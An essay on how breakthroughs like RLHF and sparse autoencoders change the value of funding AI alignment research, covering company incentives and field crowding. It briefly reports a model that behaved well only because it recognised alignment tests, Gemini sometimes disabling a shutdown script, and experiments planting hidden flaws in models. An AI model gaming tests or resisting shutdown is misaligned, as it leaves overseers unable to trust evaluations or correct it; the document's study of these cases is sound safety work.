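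These attractions would have drawn people in without any breakthrough, but success can add to them. A new method leaves behind software, tutorials and obvious next experiments, which are much of what makes a field easy to enter. Olah's early work did this for interpretability. A breakthrough may therefore bring in more people several years later than in the first few months, which would make its effect easy to miss.

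A newer claim might give a cleaner test. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, claimed to have made sense of far more of an old model's neurons than before, though Nanda doubts that the method can give a complete picture. A funder who recorded the staffing of several agendas now could check in two years whether interpretability had gained more staff than the others. Nobody appears to have kept such records for the earlier breakthroughs, so the evidence on them is mostly anecdote and hindsight.

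### Whether safety funders made a difference

People dispute whether safety funders made interpretability research start earlier or grow faster at all. Sceptics argue that companies had a market incentive to understand their own models and would have done the research anyway. Defenders have sometimes replied by citing experiments in which interpretability tools helped find a flaw that researchers had planted in a model. Those experiments give a reason to think the research works, but they don't show what would have happened without the funders.

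A better reply is to compare companies, because those with similar products should do similar amounts of interpretability research if market incentives alone explain it. One defender counted citations to recent interpretability papers and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, with the rest far behind. That order roughly matches an outside rating of the companies' safety practices. But the count came from a quick search, and Anthropic's habit of publishing on its own website distorts it. The companies also differ in many ways besides how much they care about safety.

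History partly supports the sceptics. By 2016, researchers in natural-language processing with no connection to the safety community were already studying the insides of neural networks, so safety funders can hardly claim to have started the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from this older tradition and have many complaints about the newer one, still credit the newer community with much of the field's recent growth, and note that charities linked to effective altruism gave it millions of dollars in grants. They expect some generous funding to disappear if the safety community loses interest, but think many researchers would carry on. If their account is right, funders made the field grow faster, though nobody has measured by how much.

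If they did, some of the inflow resulted from earlier grants. A funder might count the arrival of companies and investors as part of what her money achieved, even though it lowers the value of her next grant.

Outside AI, the economists Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen tested whether government research spending draws in private research spending, using industry data from OECD countries and data on French firms. Because governments may support industries that were about to grow anyway, they used changes in defence research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. They found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to roughly a 5 per cent rise in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Firms also hired more research staff, so the extra money didn't go only on higher wages.

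This supports the idea that money attracts money even without a breakthrough. It is less clear how far this applies to alignment. A defence contract pays a company to build up laboratories and staff that it can then use for its own products, whereas most safety grants go to nonprofits and academics. If the same ratio held, doubling philanthropic funding would raise private funding by about 40 per cent. Total investment in Goodfire rose from $7 million to $207 million in a year and a half, so most of that increase must have had another cause.

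### How much of the inflow is new

Part of the growth is a change of name. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that came to do much the same work. The older one, in language processing, held its first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 and had its own track at the field's main conference by 2020. The newer one began in computer vision, where Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from methods that highlight which pixels matter to an image classifier. His approach was new in vision, but when his group and others turned to language models in 2021, they were continuing what the older community was already doing, often without knowing it.

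Members of the older community complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their tools. Many of them later adopted the newcomers' label because the students, grants and attention were going to work under that label. By 2024 people were using "mechanistic" to mean at least four things: a search for causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, the work of one particular community, and interpretability in general. The word was used so loosely that one popular guide counted a technique as mechanistic but not the paper it credited with the technique.

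This can greatly change a funder's estimate of what one more researcher is worth. To take invented numbers, suppose she believes that a field has grown from 10 researchers to 300. On the logarithmic curve, one more researcher is worth a thirtieth of what one was worth before, unless the work has become more productive. But if 100 of the 300 were already doing the same work under another name, the field has grown from 110 to 300, and the value of one more researcher has fallen to about 37 per cent of its old level. The field is equally crowded today in both cases, but in the second it was more crowded before the breakthrough than the funder thought, so the breakthrough changed less.

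Relabeling their work can also lead researchers to change what they work on. Someone who takes a grant for mechanistic interpretability may drop her old project and start on sparse autoencoders. She is then new to the agenda but not to the field, so a headcount of the field would not show her move.

### Research by people who aren't trying to help

In 2020 Gavin Leech, who later worked on the shallow review, made a similar argument about AI safety as a whole. Funders had called the field tiny, and he thought they were overlooking academics whose work helped with safety whether or not they meant it to. He began with an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and asked what share of their work was relevant:

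$$\text{relevant share} = C \times O \times T + S \times T$$

Here *C* is the share of academic AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and *O* is the fraction of that work that also makes current systems safer. *S* is the share that aims directly to make current systems safer. *T* is the fraction of all this short-term safety work that would also help to align much more advanced systems. Leech then counted relevant academic work as worth a fifth as much as work aimed at the problem.

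In an invented example, there are 90,000 academics, *C* is 70 per cent, *O* and *S* are 5 per cent each, and *T* is 10 per cent. The relevant share is then 0.85 per cent, or 765 people, which the discount reduces to the equivalent of about 150. Leech had found 94 people who had posted on the main alignment forum since late 2018, 37 of whom worked on the subject full-time, so the academics would be contributing at least as much as the dedicated researchers. If *T* is 2 per cent instead, the 150 falls to about 30. Leech's own ranges were so wide that he warned readers not to trust the averages, and he based his case on the claim that the academic contribution was probably not negligible. He left out industry and the best-known academic safety groups, which made the estimate more cautious.

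The main objection was that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. One critic guessed that the dedicated community did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. In the example above, that would leave the academics with the equivalent of 40 people and imply a discount of about 95 per cent instead of 80. The same critic pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades but two from the dedicated community in a single year, and had ranked those two higher. Another reader thought that working without the goal in mind might reduce the value of the work by between 10 and 98 per cent, a range wide enough to fit almost any conclusion.

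Another respondent accepted the estimate but doubted that it mattered, because most problems get help from people who aren't working on them. Counting that help lowers the priority of AI safety only if AI safety gets more of it than other problems do. The same applies to alignment agendas. Interpretability probably gets more than most, since companies and regulators have long wanted explanations of what AI systems do. Yet one practitioner who was installing AI models in hospitals judged that over 90 per cent of research on explaining AI decisions was of little use to anyone who wanted to know how the models worked. If so, a count of papers on "explainability" would badly overstate how crowded mechanistic interpretability is.

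Looking back, Leech thought that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound, and that industry would matter more than he had allowed. The review's figure of over 500 people working on iterative alignment, most of them at companies, fits his view of industry, though he also worked on the review. He had also predicted that outside work would grow as AI became more capable and ordinary legal and commercial pressures increased. This growth could happen without a breakthrough in alignment, which makes it even harder to tell how much of any inflow a breakthrough caused.

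### Whether researchers can switch

When someone joins interpretability, another agenda loses a researcher only if that person would otherwise have worked on it. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda complained that people in AI safety think too much about neglectedness and assume that researchers can move between subfields more easily than they can. He expected to be much less effective outside interpretability, even leaving aside what he had learned on the job, because quick feedback motivates him and he finds the field's problems beautiful. Other researchers have made the same point about theoretical work, where someone can go months without knowing whether she is making progress.

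If interpretability researchers would otherwise have built commercial products, their arrival has taken no one away from the neglected agendas. But a funder also can't fix the imbalance just by moving money, because researchers aren't equally productive in every agenda. Suppose an hour of good theoretical work is worth three times as much as an hour of interpretability, but a particular interpretability researcher would be only a quarter as productive as a theorist. Paying her to switch would make her work a quarter less valuable. A grant to theory does more good only if someone suited to theory is available to take it, and there may not be many such people when an agenda has only five or ten researchers.

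The argument is weaker for people who haven't specialised. A student choosing her first project has no expertise to lose, and may not know yet which kind of problem she likes. Nanda himself says that anyone who is indifferent between the fields should probably pick a more neglected one. So a funder who wants to shift labour after a breakthrough would do better to pay for training and mentors in the smaller agendas than to recruit from the larger one. The effect would take a few years to appear, which is a drawback for anyone who shares Coefficient Giving's view of how soon transformative AI may arrive.

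## What companies take over for their own reasons, and what they leave

Premise 2 is that newcomers do work the funder would otherwise have paid for. Companies can bring far more money than most newcomers, and they have reason to pay for alignment research that improves a product, satisfies a regulator or prevents a scandal. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model on human ratings. It began as safety research in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used it in building ChatGPT.

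### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score, called the reward. Somebody has to write the scoring rule, and for many tasks nobody knows how. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot meant to scramble an egg. A simple rule based on the robot's sensors would often let it score well without doing what people wanted. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this difficulty to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values, and hoped their method of learning from human preferences would be a step towards addressing them.

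Their method learns the scoring rule from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model gives each clip a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent when the totals are equal and 73 per cent when A's is one point higher. Meanwhile the system learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can. People keep comparing clips of its latest behaviour, because otherwise it can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

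People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the system did. Most of the standard tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a scoring rule for, with about an hour of feedback.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same idea to turn GPT-3, a model that predicts the next word of a text, into one that follows instructions. The project belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, which hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

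1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers with higher scores.

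The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When answers should have used only information in the prompt, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's. InstructGPT produced somewhat less toxic text but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

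A company that sells access to a language model has good reason to want this even without a safety argument, because its customers are happier with the answers and it may be able to please them with a much smaller model.

### The dispute over its impact

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, worked on RLHF at OpenAI until he left at the start of 2021. He writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work so that people would take an interest in its deeper problems. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After a follow-up paper made the method look ready for products, some of his colleagues began to apply it, and their effort eventually became a separate team. The handover from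 safety research to product development therefore happened partly inside one company.

Christiano never expected simple RLHF to be enough. People can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well in training and then do something harmful too quickly for anyone to stop it. But he thought it was hard to make progress on these problems without first solving the basic ones. Few people will care about speculative failures of RLHF if nobody has built it, and researchers learn more about its failures by studying a real system than by arguing about an imaginary one. More ambitious methods also use many of the same parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and both learn from the judge's decision.

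The main objection is that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because simpler methods such as imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He added that as RLHF became more important, it became more likely that someone else would have developed it. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

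One critic found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. He guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of investment in capabilities. He doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF training in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

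Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI made it a conversational assistant that was easy to try, at a time when people didn't realise how good language models had become. He thought training it to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The critic later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a counterexample. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, though he was relying on someone else's guess, and it had behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable.

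The two disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano said he was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. These figures are all guesses, but they suggest that people who disagreed strongly about RLHF were arguing about weeks or a few months.

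If others would have developed RLHF at the same time and in the same way, the original research did no harm by speeding up AI, but it did no good either. A reader made roughly this point, and Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters. How much it matters depends on what people can do with the extra time.

Christiano thought the best argument against the impact of his own work was that most of the research building on RLHF didn't work well with models of GPT-3's generation, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that suited smaller models. He had expected debate and similar techniques to start giving interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Since he had valued RLHF largely as a foundation for such techniques, having it early was worth less than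 he had hoped.

### Whether to leave RLHF to companies

In an online discussion of RLHF, one participant gave an argument for leaving it to companies. AI companies need their products to do what they want, so they will use human feedback anyway. People worry about AI because they expect this not to be enough. On this view, safety researchers should therefore study how human feedback might fail, for instance when a model learns to do whatever earns good ratings instead of what the raters actually want. The participant added that he hadn't thought about this view much and so didn't really hold it.

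Another participant agreed with it as a general rule but thought RLHF might be important enough to deserve attention even though it was less neglected than other work. Safety researchers might also try versions that a product team wouldn't. Redwood Research, for example, had tried to make its reward model's error rate extremely low, far lower than a chatbot might need. And a decade earlier, people in the field had despaired of ever writing human values into a reward function. If everyone now assumed that companies would use something like RLHF, that was progress, and safety researchers might have helped bring it about.

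This participant claimed no expertise, but the historical caveat is good. In 2022 it was reasonable to say that companies would do the work anyway, because OpenAI had shown that it was cheap and that customers liked the results. But in 2017 many researchers didn't think it was practical. The same advice could have been wrong for a funder before the breakthrough and right a few years later.

### Three reasons for companies to do safety research

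Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to work out which other kinds of safety research companies would do without philanthropic help. They collected 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into eleven approaches. They then considered three incentives: safety research might improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful.

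| Approach | Papers | Share | What they expected from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Continued research |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Continued research |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 | 13% | Continued research |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous properties) | 9 | 11% | Continued research |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some increase, especially if models start to seek power |
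| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some increase if results are promising |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods that would be safer from the start) | 2 | 3% | Little new incentive |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% | Little new incentive |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Little new incentive |
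| Control | 0 | 0% | Some increase if outsiders show that it works |

The first four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers (86 per cent). All three incentives favour RLHF, because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful. They favour interpretability less clearly. Most customers never see interpretability work, though it may attract technical staff. It could help a company meet rules that require AI decisions to be explainable, but progress might also encourage governments to introduce such rules.

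Model organisms satisfy none of them. Publicity about a model deliberately made deceptive could alarm people, and the research could provide evidence for new regulation. It could also expose the company to legal liability by showing that it knew about a danger. A reader of the study objected that the effect on regulation depends on the results. If researchers tried hard to build a misaligned model and failed, that would suggest alignment was easier than people feared and weaken the case for regulation.

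The percentages are less reliable than they look. *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a short post about the study, calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said the dataset missed about half of his team's output and used a very broad definition of research on human feedback. He listed three missing papers, two missing blog posts, and two more papers that would count under a similarly broad definition of interpretability. Oscar Delaney replied that the search had covered only papers with certain words in their titles or links on the companies' websites.

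Adding all seven items would raise interpretability's share from 24 to 30 per cent and lower that of human feedback from 39 to 36. The order would stay the same, so the mistake matters little for the large categories, but two or three missing papers could double the count in a small one. The zero for multi-agent safety is partly an artefact, because the search didn't cover work that Google DeepMind had published on interactions between AI systems. The zero for control isn't much evidence of reluctance either, because Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly used that label.

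### How far the predictions can be trusted

Delaney and colleagues called their predictions tentative and gave no probabilities, and no dates beyond "the next few years". A prediction of "some increase" would be hard to disprove, particularly when companies may not publish the new work. The best test would be to run the same search on later papers, with DeepMind's missing work added to both periods.

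*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial test of the prediction that the large categories would stay large. It examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and found that companies were increasingly concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release. This fits the prediction, but only the last eight months of the data come after the earlier study, and some of the papers were taken from that study's dataset. The paper's categories are also too broad to test the predictions about the small approaches.

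The prediction about model organisms looks doubtful, at least for Anthropic. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei described an experiment in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. This counts as model-organism research under the study's definition. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, since Anthropic researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue whatever the company's incentives. But they deliberately left the values of companies and their staff out of the analysis, because they were unsure how values would affect research priorities and thought profit might come to matter more. Such an analysis will tend to miss research that a company does because its staff believe in it.

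The prediction about control depends on outsiders first showing that it works. Redwood's large grant from Coefficient Giving suggests that outsiders are still doing much of this research, but it is little evidence of whether companies have joined them. One reader asked why the study hadn't listed control among the approaches likely to need outside help, since it found no company papers on control and few incentives for companies to work on it. The study's implicit answer is that control doesn't conflict with companies' interests, which is a weaker reason to expect investment than the direct benefit RLHF offered.

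Safety by design shows that work companies avoid isn't always neglected. The British government's research agency ARIA had committed £59 million to one version of it, which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system stays below a set level of risk. A funder who looked only at the number of company papers might have thought the field badly needed her money.

An analyst who applied the three incentives to RLHF in 2017 might have predicted that companies would not take it up. Researchers had used the method to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. It had no effect on any company's reputation, no regulation required it, and many researchers thought it would never be practical. The possible benefits to products were visible, since Christiano and colleagues wrote that learning complex goals could greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning. But the analyst might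 well have judged those benefits too distant to interest a company, as Delaney and colleagues judged debate in 2024. Incentives change when researchers make a method cheap to use or show that it works, and grants may enable them to do that.

This makes it easier to predict that companies will continue profitable work than that they will never start unprofitable work. A funder can be fairly confident that companies will keep improving RLHF, but she should be less confident that they will ignore an unprofitable approach for years, especially if it has enthusiasts inside a company.

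### What companies leave undone

Companies leave some work undone even within an approach they like. The study's human feedback category includes RLHF, which is ready to use, and methods such as debate that may need years of research. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the ready-to-use methods because those bring benefits sooner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies add $80 million a year to research on human feedback, and that $8 million of it goes to methods such as debate. If a funder would have paid only for those methods, the overlap share is 10 per cent. But if those methods were previously getting $4 million a year, their funding has tripled to $12 million. On the logarithmic curve, the next dollar spent on them is worth a third as much as before, unless the work has become more productive. A low overlap share doesn't rule out severe crowding in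 a small part of an agenda. A funder should therefore compare the overlapping money with what that part was already getting.

**Unpublished methods.** Companies may keep safety research private because a paper could help a competitor build a better product or an attacker get around a safeguard, or because nobody has time to write it up. Delaney and colleagues thought that robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished, so it may be less neglected than it looks from the count of published papers. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. As a result, a funder may pay for work that a company has already done privately.

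But that grant wouldn't be entirely wasted. If one company solves a problem and keeps the solution to itself, the other companies' models are no safer. A public version of the same result can still help them, and lets outsiders check it. The funder needs to know which companies have the method, but when companies keep it secret, she can't tell.

**Problems that don't hurt sales.** RLHF teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so it does least to fix answers that look good but aren't. Users will complain about an offensive reply but may be satisfied with a convincing falsehood. The difficulty grows as models take on work that their raters can't judge, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Christiano wanted further research on cases where people can't easily check the answer, on rare failures with very high stakes, and on models that "know" what their users want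 but do something else. He wanted each project to show that it addressed an important failure, and didn't think improving RLHF was automatically good for alignment.

Companies have a reason to work on some of these problems. An honest model, for example, would be more useful, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more research on honesty if the early results were promising. Companies are most likely to leave undone the work on failures that are rare, hard to notice, or likely only in future models.

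**Behaviour after release.** Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in real use, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of company papers matched, compared with 6 per cent of university papers. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, so the share of safety papers would be higher, and a keyword search will miss relevant work that uses other words. The counts for individual topics are more informative. (They aren't always whole papers in the original, because the researchers divided each paper among its authors' institutions.)

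| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Companies write relatively many papers about accuracy, which their customers notice and care about, and relatively few about misinformation, which does much of its harm to people who aren't their customers. We would expect this if usefulness guides their research, but the numbers are small. Medicine also fits the pattern less well, since hospitals and patients would certainly care about mistakes.

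A grant for research on released models still might not do much good, because companies hold the records of how people use their systems and what goes wrong. Outsiders have to rely on press reports, public tests and limited collections of chat logs. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers access to privacy-protected data, with legal protection for both sides. Without such access, the work is hard to do, which may be part of why it is neglected. A funder might achieve more by paying for efforts to obtain access than by paying for another study without it.

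**Outside checking.** Testing their own models lets companies tell customers and regulators that a model passed, and it may also teach them how to make models more capable. But companies also have a reason to design tests that aren't too difficult. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommended that governments and philanthropists support safety evaluations however much companies spend on them. They made this exception for none of the other large categories.

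Paying an outside firm only partly solves the problem, because a company can choose a firm whose tests are easy to pass. Financial auditors have faced a similar temptation to be lenient with the companies that pay them. Companies can't supply a tester who doesn't depend on them for money, so even a large increase in their spending leaves this part of the work undone. The overlap share for independent checking may be close to zero.

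Independence from companies can make a check less accurate, though. Conmy could see what was missing from an outside count of DeepMind's papers because he worked there. The best outside checkers would have a company's information without taking its money, which requires the company to cooperate or a law to compel it. Otherwise, a funder can pay for tests of publicly available models, but not for a good view of what a company does internally.

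### When adoption becomes costly

RLHF was unusually easy for companies to adopt because it made models both safer and more useful. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did find that it made GPT-3 worse at some standard tasks, including answering questions about a text and translating from French, a loss they called an alignment tax. But they greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning, and the contractors who rated the answers liked them just as much.

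Other methods may force that choice. An AI system that manages a supply chain is more valuable if it can make long plans and pursue its goals persistently, but these tendencies worry people who study power-seeking. Delaney and colleagues thought that some ways of limiting them would make an AI system less commercially valuable, and so make companies less interested in the research. RLHF might also become more expensive as the work gets harder to judge and raters need more time or expertise. Researchers have responded by using AI systems to rate the answers, which costs less. A company that switches to AI raters has an obvious reason to check whether customers still like the answers, but a weaker reason to check whether the raters miss failures that people would have caught.

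Some evidence suggests that companies relax safeguards when it suits them. Strauss and colleagues report that Meta allowed explicit content in romantic role-play with its chatbots even after another company, Character.ai, faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They also report that OpenAI removed restrictions on making images of real people. The researchers chose these two examples to support their argument, and both concern content rules, which a company can change more easily than the way it trains a model. The examples show that a company can withdraw a safeguard, but not how often companies do so or whether cost was the reason.

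Christiano was fairly optimistic that companies would adopt RLHF, at least when they ran into ordinary failures it could fix, and especially as it got easier to use. That seems right for failures that customers notice, because dropping RLHF would bring the complaints back. His view is less reassuring about safeguards against rare or future failures, because a company could abandon one and see no difference for years.

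A funder who counts on companies to continue some work should consider whether they would still do so if it made their products slower or less capable. Her grants might help most by reducing those effects before companies have to decide. OpenAI had good reason to reduce the alignment tax on RLHF because it already wanted to use the method. Nobody has the same reason to reduce the tax on a method that no company uses yet.

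## Whether the easy results run out

After a breakthrough, researchers use up some of the easy results, because they do the most obvious experiments first. But the breakthrough also gives them a new tool, which can make easy what was out of reach a year earlier. Premise 3, that the next unit of effort achieves less as total effort grows, depends on easy results being used up. Premise 4 is that this decline in returns outweighs the gain in productivity, so it fails if the tool opens up good projects faster than newcomers can finish them.

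Paper counts won't show which effect is stronger, because a new tool makes papers easier to write whether or not anyone needs them. The resources needed for each useful finding would be better evidence. Comparisons with simple methods would also help, because a technique that does no better at a task than asking the model a question adds nothing to that task. So would knowing how often the research changes a real safety decision, such as whether to release a model. Nobody seems to have tracked the resources needed for each finding in interpretability, but researchers have often compared its tools with simple methods and have described a few cases in which the tools affected the testing of a real model.

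### What sparse autoencoders promised

Sparse autoencoders, the tool behind the rush of interpretability papers in 2023 and 2024, were meant to solve a problem with studying neurons one at a time. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that it is active tells a researcher little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. *EasySteer* (2025), a paper on software for steering language models, gives the two steps as

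$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers describing the model's activity at one point. The first step turns it into a much longer list, *f*, of feature strengths (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). The second step approximately rebuilds *h* from *f*. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while keeping most entries in *f* at zero. If training goes well, each entry matches a concept a person can recognise, such as a particular bridge. A researcher can then read off what the model is representing, or try to steer the model by adding a feature's column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> to *h*.

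According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team hoped this method might make any part of a model's activity readable, which would have made much of the field's other work easier. It also needs no labelled examples, so it can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

### How they did against simpler methods

*Position* (2025), a paper that recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns, reviews several tests in which they did badly at other jobs. One is concept detection, which means telling whether a given concept appears in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues measured this with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. In the detection tests that *Position* reviews, four simpler methods beat the sparse autoencoder. They include prompting and the obvious alternative, logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum of the model's raw activity to labelled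 examples.

*AxBench* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders also did worse than prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) at steering a model's answers. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a prompt to bring up a chosen concept, and the researchers put that prompt before the user's instruction. A language model then rated how strongly the concept came through in the answer, from 0 to 2.

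The detection result is not very surprising, because the feature list *f* is calculated from *h*. It can't hold any information about a concept that *h* lacks, and it loses some because the rebuilding is imperfect. With enough labelled examples, a classifier that uses *h* should do at least as well as one that uses *f*. The sparse version mostly failed to do better on unfamiliar data, although Nanda's team had expected it to. One study found sparse autoencoders better at detecting personal information, except on English-only data, where they did worse.

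Researchers still dispute the steering result. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims, in response to AxBench, that they can outperform simple baselines. So a new tool can lose to a simple method partly because people are still learning to use it, and a funder who relied on a single early comparison might drop it too soon.

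In all these tests, the researcher already knows what she is looking for. Sparse autoencoders have a better record when she doesn't. Google DeepMind credits them with showing that a model has an internal representation of whether it can recall facts about a person or place, and with helping to extract a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model.

In premise 4's terms, the 2023 breakthrough raised productivity a lot for discovery and little or not at all for detection and steering, but it drew money and people for all three. The tool may never have been much good at some of the jobs people hoped it would do, so this isn't quite a case of easy results running out, though the effect on the value of the next grant is similar. A funder could easily have missed this because the field's usual measure of progress, how accurately a sparse autoencoder could rebuild *h* with a given number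 of active features, kept improving. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on such improvements and later judged that it had learned little in the first six months about whether the method would deliver.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In late 2025 the team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter directly for making AGI go well, test its progress on measurable tasks, and try the simplest methods first. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and had found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps.

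Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on the model before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A small interpretability team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda's team thinks it unlikely in this case that the subtraction itself caused some of the misbehaviour, but considers the possibility important to check.

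This kind of evidence ought to count most, because the research repaired a test that a company was using on a model it was about to release. But the best method was a direction taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite the effort the field had put into them. In another case, Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority, and made the prompt clearer. The model then always complied, and the team never needed to examine its internals.

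In the announcement, Google DeepMind also says it thinks it is now much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models, which fewer people have explored, than by studying sparse autoencoders. These easy results came from more capable models rather than from a breakthrough in interpretability. For years, researchers had predicted that models would behave differently when they knew they were being tested, but they could hardly study this behaviour before 2025 because it was rare. Progress in AI therefore keeps creating new easy problems for interpretability, even as older topics get crowded. This is evidence against premise 3 for interpretability as a whole, but it supports the premise for sparse autoencoders.

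Outside grantees may get less of this new supply. Lindsey's team was among the first to study the internals of each new Anthropic model, and it could use private training data. A university group usually has to wait for a comparable model that anyone can download.

### Whether the team gave up too early

The main objection to the change is that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and nobody can predict what they will be good for. One critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Nanda's team concedes that the objection might be right, and its members disagree about it. The team answers that researchers already do plenty of curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher should lean away from it. The team doesn't claim that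 ambitious work should stop, and finds it hard to tell whether such work is overcrowded.

A few disappointing years are also weak evidence against research of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that ambitious interpretability has a 5 per cent chance each year of a discovery that transforms the field. It would then have about a 90 per cent chance of making no such discovery in two years. The chance of making one would be 14 per cent within three years and 64 per cent within twenty. Two funders who agree about how promising the research is could therefore rank it differently if one expects AGI much sooner. Nanda's team particularly values work that brings benefits within two to five years.

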